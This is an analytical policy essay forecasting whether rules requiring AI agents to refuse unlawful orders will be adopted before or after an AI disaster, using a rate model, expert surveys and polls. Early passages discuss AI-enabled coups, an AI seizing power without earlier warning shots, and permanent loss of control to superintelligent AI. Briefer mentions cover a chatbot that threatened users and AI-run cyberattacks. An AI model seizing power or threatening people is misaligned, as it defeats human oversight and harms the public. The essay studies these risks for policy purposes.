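AI could make a coup much faster. Whoever controlled a superintelligent AI could subvert any political or military authority in a "snap coup", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). This would require a large lead in AI, which nobody has yet, and rivals with systems nearly as good might detect the attempt.

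If the AI itself were seizing power, there might be no smaller disaster first. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt beforehand. A disaster that people survived would almost certainly involve a weaker AI, and they might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might ask for permission to build better AI faster for defence.

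That argument is weaker for human plotters, who often act too early or misjudge their support. About half of the nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950 failed. Advice from a capable AI agent would presumably lower the failure rate.

A failed attempt may also reassure people. In a comment quoted below *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people have to infer that an event was a "warning shot". Since nothing terrible has happened yet, some people see a narrow escape while others see proof that the danger was exaggerated. After a failed coup in the United States, many people would say that the system had worked.

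Whether the smaller abuse comes before a seizure of power depends partly on how likely each is in a given year. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that an abuse is exposed and the legislature responds with an order-refusal rule, and a 0.5% chance that someone seizes power. If these rates stay constant, the chance that the rule comes first is about 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%.

Now suppose agencies replace half the employees who might have exposed an abuse, which halves the rate of useful scandals to 1%. The chance that one comes before a successful seizure falls to about 67%. If obedient AI also doubles the rate of successful seizures to 1%, the chance falls to 50%. These rates are invented, but the direction of the change matters. As AI agents do more government work, a useful scandal becomes less likely and a successful seizure more likely.

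### Lawmakers with something to lose

Legislators might act early out of self-interest, because in a coup they would be among the first people to lose their power and perhaps their freedom. They had less personal reason to regulate airlines before a plane crash, because few of them expected to be on board.

The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this idea, since governments took the bomb seriously years before anyone exploded one. But the American government responded first by building it, and proposed international control only in 1946, after destroying two cities with it. People who fear that a rival will use AI to seize power may likewise try to control AI first. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, and another replied that this was "just doing a coup before someone else does".

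Fear is more likely to produce a neutral rule when nobody knows who will hold power next. The 22nd Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits presidents to two elected terms, is a useful precedent. Congress proposed it in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. Roosevelt's long tenure was not a disaster, and many supported the amendment because they disliked his policies. The amendment exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president.

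An order-refusal rule could copy that exemption by taking effect after the next presidential election. The sitting president would give up little, and each party could imagine the other winning. But the rule wouldn't cover the government's agents until then, which is a serious drawback if the current president is the danger. A constitutional amendment doesn't need the president's signature, as an ordinary law normally does, but the 22nd Amendment took almost four years to ratify.

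### Other governments

A successful coup stops lawmaking only where it happens. American states could still bind their own police and tax officials as long as the new rulers left them alone, and other countries could legislate for their own agents.

*Law-Following AI* gives two early signs that lawmakers outside Washington are interested. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties, among the traits developers would have to consider. Several American state bills would have made some developers liable when their models injured people through criminal or tortious behavior. These measures would not require AI to refuse unlawful orders, but they might lead a developer to train all its models to follow the law, although governments can ask for special versions.

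A coup abroad could also be the disaster that prompts a law at home. The coup in Chile closed that country's Congress, but it helped bring about a law restraining the American president. In September 1974, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had spent millions of dollars to undermine Chile's elected president before the coup. That December, the U.S. Congress barred the agency from most covert operations abroad unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress.

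If somebody used obedient AI agents to overthrow a government overseas, American lawmakers would have a vivid example and could still act on it. But they might dismiss it as something that happens only in weaker democracies. If the first such coup happened in the United States, other countries might be free to legislate but unable to resist an American government that had the best AI.

### Is it too early for a rule?

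Some people think that AI laws should wait for better evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, he said that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little because there is no past data to calibrate them. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

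Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote and criticise all three positions in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable but think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure, and a good record can reassure people right up to a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The three researchers add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests asked for more proof to delay regulation.

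They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because they produce that evidence. The researchers list 15 process goals, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

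An order-refusal rule is mostly substantive, so this argument does not fully support adopting one now. It does support requiring agencies to log the orders they give AI agents, report refusals and protect employees who expose abuse. These requirements would make it harder to hide the smaller abuses that a legislature could learn from, though they would not oblige an agent to refuse anything.

The risk of a coup is another reason not to wait for evidence, though Casper and colleagues do not rely on it. Waiting makes sense only if somebody will be free to act on the evidence when it arrives, and a coup could take that freedom away.

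Opponents can reply that an early rule would entrench mistakes, as the 1,500-hour rule for pilots arguably did. A legislature might choose the wrong list of laws, or make agents so cautious that they obstruct ordinary work. This is a good objection to a broad rule for private companies, but it is less persuasive against a rule that restrains a president, because such rules often weaken with time. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials, but it let the law expire in 1999, once investigations had hurt administrations of both parties.

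One of the two possible errors is also easier to correct, because Congress could amend a clumsy order-refusal rule the following year. Suppose a crude rule would halve a 0.5% annual risk of a successful seizure of power. It would prevent one seizure every 400 years on average, so it would be worth having if losing democracy were more than 400 times as bad as a year of the rule's mistakes. If the annual risk were only 0.01%, losing democracy would have to be more than 20,000 times as bad.

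Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here, since nobody knows the risk. Past coups offer some guidance, but very few have succeeded in rich, long-established democracies, and none of the plotters had AI agents. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer the narrow version of the rule, because its mistakes would do less harm.

### Which disasters leave room to learn?

| Disaster or near miss | Who could still change the law? | Room to learn |
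|---|---|---|
| AI accident, or an attack by criminals | The existing legislature | Yes, but perhaps not about unlawful orders |
| Mass abuse by a government that can still lose an election | The existing legislature or the next one | Yes, if somebody exposes it |
| Failed seizure of power | The legislature that survived it | Yes |
| Successful seizure that depends on human soldiers | The new rulers; legislatures abroad | Little at home, perhaps for decades |
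| Successful seizure enforced by automated forces | The new rulers; perhaps legislatures abroad | Perhaps never at home |
| Permanent loss of control to a superintelligent AI | Nobody | None |

A failed seizure of power would give lawmakers the clearest lesson about obedience, but it would often fall below the threshold for a disaster. South Korea's six hours of martial law killed nobody, so a law that followed a similar event would count as event-driven rather than as a response to a disaster. A successful seizure would clearly exceed the threshold, but it might leave nobody in the country both willing and able to enact the rule.

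The main exception is mass abuse by a government that later loses power. Such abuse can be grave enough to count as a disaster while leaving elections and courts in place, as the domestic spying Congress investigated in the 1970s did. So anyone who expects an order-refusal rule to follow a disaster is relying mostly on this kind of disaster, and on a government insider who learns of the abuse and is willing to talk.

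## How likely is a refusal mandate before a disaster?

The United States will probably reach the end of 2031 without a federal rule requiring the government's AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, whether or not an AI disaster happens. A reasonable estimate is a 5% chance that lawmakers adopt such a rule without a disaster prompting them, and a 4% chance that they adopt one because of a disaster. Such rules are more likely in other places and for private companies' agents. These numbers are judgements, and readers who disagree with an input can replace it and recalculate.

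### Three forecasts

Most published forecasts about AI legislation don't address laws requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders. Mantic's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers only new safety requirements on a "private entity", so a rule for a tax agency's own AI agents would not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked only about Acts of Congress, not agency regulations.

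Three other forecasts fit order-refusal rules better. Each asks whether something will happen by 31 December 2031:

- Congress or a federal agency adopts an order-refusal rule for AI agents that the US government uses.
- The European Union, Britain or a US state adopts one for AI agents that public bodies there use.
- Any of these governments, including the US federal government, adopts one for AI agents that private companies build or use.

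A rule counts only if it meets five conditions:

- It is a statute or a regulation with the force of law. Executive orders, contract terms and guidance don't count, because the government that wrote them can easily withdraw them.
- It requires somebody to ensure that the agents are, in the words of O'Keefe and colleagues, "designed to refuse to take illegal actions in the service of their principals".
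- The person who gave an order cannot override the refusal alone, though an independent lawyer or a court may.
- It covers at least three unrelated kinds of illegal act, such as unlawful surveillance, falsifying records and assault. It may be limited to plainly unlawful orders.
- If it is for government agents, it covers at least one body that can arrest, imprison, tax or spy on people.

Senator Schiff's bill on military AI would fail the third condition, because commanders would review their own orders. The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images fails the fourth. Only the date of adoption matters, so a rule that takes effect after the next election would still count.

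A rule adopted after the Minab strike would count as disaster-driven only if the deaths there were a main reason for it.

### A model with three inputs

Let q be the yearly rate at which lawmakers adopt the rule without a disaster prompting them. Let h be the yearly rate of AI disasters, and p the chance that any one disaster leads to the rule. The yearly rate at which disasters lead to the rule is then h × p.

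As in the earlier comparison of useful scandals with seizures of power, the share of rules that arrive without a disaster is one rate divided by the sum of the two:

q ÷ (q + hp)

The chance of having no rule at all shrinks a little every day. Multiplying those daily chances together over T years gives approximately exp(−(q + hp)T), so the chance of getting a rule one way or the other is:

1 − exp(−(q + hp)T)

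Suppose q is 3% a year, h is 10% a year, p is 30% and T is five years. Then hp is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% a year, the same as q, so half of all rules would arrive without a disaster. The chance of any rule within five years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. That gives a 13% chance of a rule without a disaster, a 13% chance of a rule because of one, and a 74% chance of no rule in that time.

A rule that no disaster prompted could still come after one, because lawmakers might do nothing in response to a disaster and adopt the rule later for other reasons. In the example, the chance that the rule comes before any disaster is q ÷ (q + h) × (1 − exp(−(q + h)T)), or about 11%.

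The model is simple enough to work out on a phone, and it leaves out several things that matter:

- The rates are constant, although an election can change q overnight.
- A disaster leads to a rule immediately or never. The disaster-driven rules in the historical table took up to 26 months. With a two-year delay, the chance of a rule because of a disaster falls from 13% to about 8% in the example, since a disaster in 2030 or 2031 would come too late.
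- A disaster doesn't change q. In reality, one blamed on an AI's refusal could make an order-refusal rule less likely for years.
- Legislatures remain free to act, which a successful seizure of power would prevent.

The last omission probably matters little in a five-year forecast about the United States, but it matters more in longer forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

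### How often will AI disasters happen?

The institute's survey also provides the best outside estimate of h. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the figures gives about a 16% to 18% chance by 2031, or 3% to 4% a year.

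That figure is probably too low here because the threshold for a disaster is billions of dollars rather than $100 billion, and grave violations of rights count even if they kill nobody.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a much higher figure in October 2025. They estimated an 80% chance, or about 26% a year, that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion in damage before 2032. The lower financial threshold may explain much of the difference. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the question excludes disasters in which a person ordered the AI to do harm. Those are the disasters most likely to lead to an order-refusal rule.

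Other experts are even more pessimistic. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The forecasts covered five years, and a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. That is very hard to reconcile with a 16% to 18% chance of a much smaller event. But this study deserves less weight, because the risks surely overlap and people who consider dangers one at a time may overstate each one.

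A fair range for h is 5% to 25% a year, with 15% as the central estimate. At 15%, the chance of at least one disaster in five years is about 53%.

### Would a disaster lead to this particular rule?

Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and foreign partners between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. More than 70% of the 362 respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. But "coherent" meant that the major countries follow common rules, so a treaty that let every government give its own AI agents any order could qualify.

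In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for forecasters and policy experts. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. To count as one, an event needed only to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of five major powers. Five or six people answered each question on average, so this is thin evidence. Still, the participants thought a warning could spur governments to act, and even they considered a limit unlikely after a catastrophe.

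For order-refusal rules, p depends mostly on the kind of disaster. The institute's forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They did not name government abuse of power as a main cause.

Suppose that 15% of AI disasters involve an unlawful government order and 20% of those lead to the federal rule, while 3% of all other disasters lead to it because supporters attach it to a wider bill. Then p is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 5.6%. A central estimate of 5% and a range of 2% to 15% seem reasonable. To reach the 30% in the worked example, Congress would have to adopt the rule after nearly a third of all AI disasters, including many that involved no unlawful order.

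### Would Congress act without one?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 made federal AI legislation more likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Their priorities for 2027, as described in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), include independent testing of advanced AI, clearer liability for the companies that make it and protection from rising electricity bills, but not rules requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders.

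President Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Mesa's figures, Democrats would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. They might get that many for a popular law about AI companies, but Republicans would find it much harder to vote for a law that lets software refuse the President's orders.

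The journalist Shakeel Hashim is more optimistic about AI legislation in general. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he predicted that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it. He wrote this the day after the election, when Democrats looked likely to win as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would have needed only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI guardrails. But even if Hashim is right, a law on testing and approving companies' models would do little to determine whether the government's own agents must refuse unlawful orders.

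Congress had a poor record of passing AI bills before the election. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, lists more than 40, of which only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law by 3 August. But a count of separate bills can miss provisions that Congress passes inside larger ones, and an order-refusal rule is most likely to pass in the annual defence bill. Liang's account of the Senate text of this year's defence bill shows that a Republican majority will accept some limits on military AI in that bill.

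Prices on the betting exchange Kalshi were also low. A contract on whether a law restricting AI products would pass by the end of 2026 stood at 32% in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and at 17% in June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Part of that fall came from the shorter time left. If the chance of passage per month had stayed constant, the price would still have fallen to about 24% by June. Traders had staked only about $7,100 in total, and both prices predate the disclosure of the AI break-ins and the election.

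A longer-term forecast gives a better starting point for q. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2025) gave a 35% chance, or about 13% a year, that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. If one in 13 such measures included an order-refusal rule for government agents, q would be about 1%. The 13% is probably too low since the election, but one in 13 is probably too high, because nobody has yet introduced a bill in Congress that would meet the five conditions.

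The rate will also change over time. A plausible path is 0.4% a year while Trump is in office and 1.4% a year from 2029 to 2031, which averages 1% over the five years. The later figure isn't higher because the rule would also reduce his successor's power. The range for q should be wide, from 0.3% to 3%.

### Public opinion

Voters already want AI rules, so a lack of public support can't be the main obstacle. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points. The standards in the question concerned biological weapons and AI that escapes human control. Those dangers threaten everybody, and standards against them don't restrain a president.

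The closest polling on order-refusal rules is about soldiers. In YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025), a survey of 1,108 Americans, 55% said that a member of the armed forces who believed an order from President Trump was illegal should not have followed it, while 28% said they should have. The figures for Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden were similar. The public seems to accept the principle whoever gives the order, which is encouraging for supporters of order-refusal rules. But some people who trust a soldier's conscience would not trust a machine's judgement, and the survey took place a week after the video in which six members of Congress reminded troops of their duty to refuse illegal orders.

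Opinion is more divided on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% said the military should be able to use them however it wants. In a poll published the same month by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 53% of voters opposed letting the government compel unrestricted access for military operations (*Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War*). *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, found a party split on surveillance, with 63% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans considering mass surveillance with AI too dangerous.

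### States, other countries and private companies

The EU, Britain and the 50 states are together more likely than Washington to adopt an order-refusal rule for public bodies, partly because there are 52 of them. A combined chance of 3% a year requires an average of only about 1 in 1,700 for each, though California, New York and the EU would account for much of the total. Governors and prime ministers, like presidents, dislike limits on their power, but a rule for a state's tax office doesn't raise the question of whether software may overrule the President. Democrats won several governors' races in November, and Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, interprets those results as a swing towards more oversight of AI.

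Governments would find it even easier to impose the rule on private companies' AI agents, because it would not restrain the government itself. Forecasters already expect governments to be fairly willing to restrain companies. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

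Some companies may not resist a refusal mandate. After the break-ins, OpenAI said it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A cyberattack run by AI agents would also be a good argument for requiring companies' agents to refuse to commit crimes. However, companies would fight a rule that made them liable for every illegal act, and legislatures have so far preferred to ban particular kinds of content. The chance of a mandate before a disaster seems to be about 4% a year.

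The table applies the model to all three forecasts, with h at 15% a year and T at five years. The last two rows use higher values of p because more legislatures could respond and, for private agents, because the match with the most likely disasters is better.

| Rule adopted by the end of 2031 | q per year | p | Without a disaster | Because of a disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, for government agents | 1% (0.3–3%) | 5% | 5% | 4% | 92% |
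| EU, Britain or a US state, for public bodies' agents | 3% (1–8%) | 10% | 13% | 7% | 80% |
| Any of these governments, for private agents | 4% (1.5–10%) | 15% | 17% | 10% | 73% |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding. If the law came two years after the disaster, the figures for rules prompted by a disaster would fall by about two-fifths.

### Which input matters most?

Changing one input at a time to the ends of its range, with the other two at their central values, shows how much each input matters for the US federal rule.

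| Input | Range | Chance of a rule without a disaster | Share of rules that arrive without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.3% to 3% | 1.5% to 13.7% | 29% to 80% |
| h | 5% to 25% | 4.8% to 4.7% | 80% to 44% |
| p | 2% to 15% | 4.8% to 4.6% | 77% to 31% |

The rate of adoption without a disaster matters most in both columns. It almost completely determines the chance of an early rule, which hardly changes even if AI disasters become five times as common. How dangerous AI is therefore has little effect on this forecast. The chance of a rule because of a disaster depends most on p, ranging from about 1.5% to 10% as p varies.

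If all three inputs are wrong, the share of federal rules that arrive without a disaster could be from 7% to 97%, so we can't be confident whether a rule would come before or after a disaster. The prediction that there will be no federal rule by the end of 2031 is much more robust. Even with every input at the top of its range, the chance of no rule by then is about 71%.

### Signs that should change the forecast

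The sizes below are rough judgements about the US federal rule.

| Sign | Change |
|---|---|
| Members of both parties introduce a bill that meets the five conditions | Double q |
| A committee adds such a rule to the annual defence bill or a spending bill | Raise q to about 15% for that year |
| Somebody exposes a government AI agent that carried out unlawful orders, in a scandal short of a disaster | Multiply q by five for two years |
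| A US state adopts the rule for its own agents | Raise q by half |
| The President elected in 2028 has promised to limit the government's use of AI | Double q from 2029 |
| The Pentagon finds that somebody had identified the school in Minab before the strike | Add about one percentage point to the chance of a rule because of a disaster |
| GSA keeps its ban on refusals in the final contract clause | Cut q by a quarter |
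| The public blames an AI's refusal for soldiers' deaths | Halve q for several years |
| Congress writes a ban on refusals into law | Cut q and p by two-thirds |

A scandal has a large effect because the AI rules closest to a duty to refuse all followed scandals, and because it would give supporters the example they lack. A committee vote has an effect for only one year, since negotiators often remove one chamber's provisions from the final defence bill. A scandal would also probably lead somebody to introduce a bill, so these two changes overlap, and seeing both would justify less than a tenfold increase in q.

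If members of both parties introduced a suitable bill in 2027 and nothing else changed, q would rise from 1% to 2%, and the chance of a federal rule without a disaster would rise from about 5% to 9%.

Some prominent events should change the federal forecast very little. Another poll showing that voters want AI rules would add almost nothing. A strong law on companies' models in 2027 would raise the forecast about private agents, but it would affect the federal forecast only if it included a clause on the government's own agents. Two quiet years shouldn't lower the federal forecast much either, because about four of its five percentage points come from the years after Trump leaves office.
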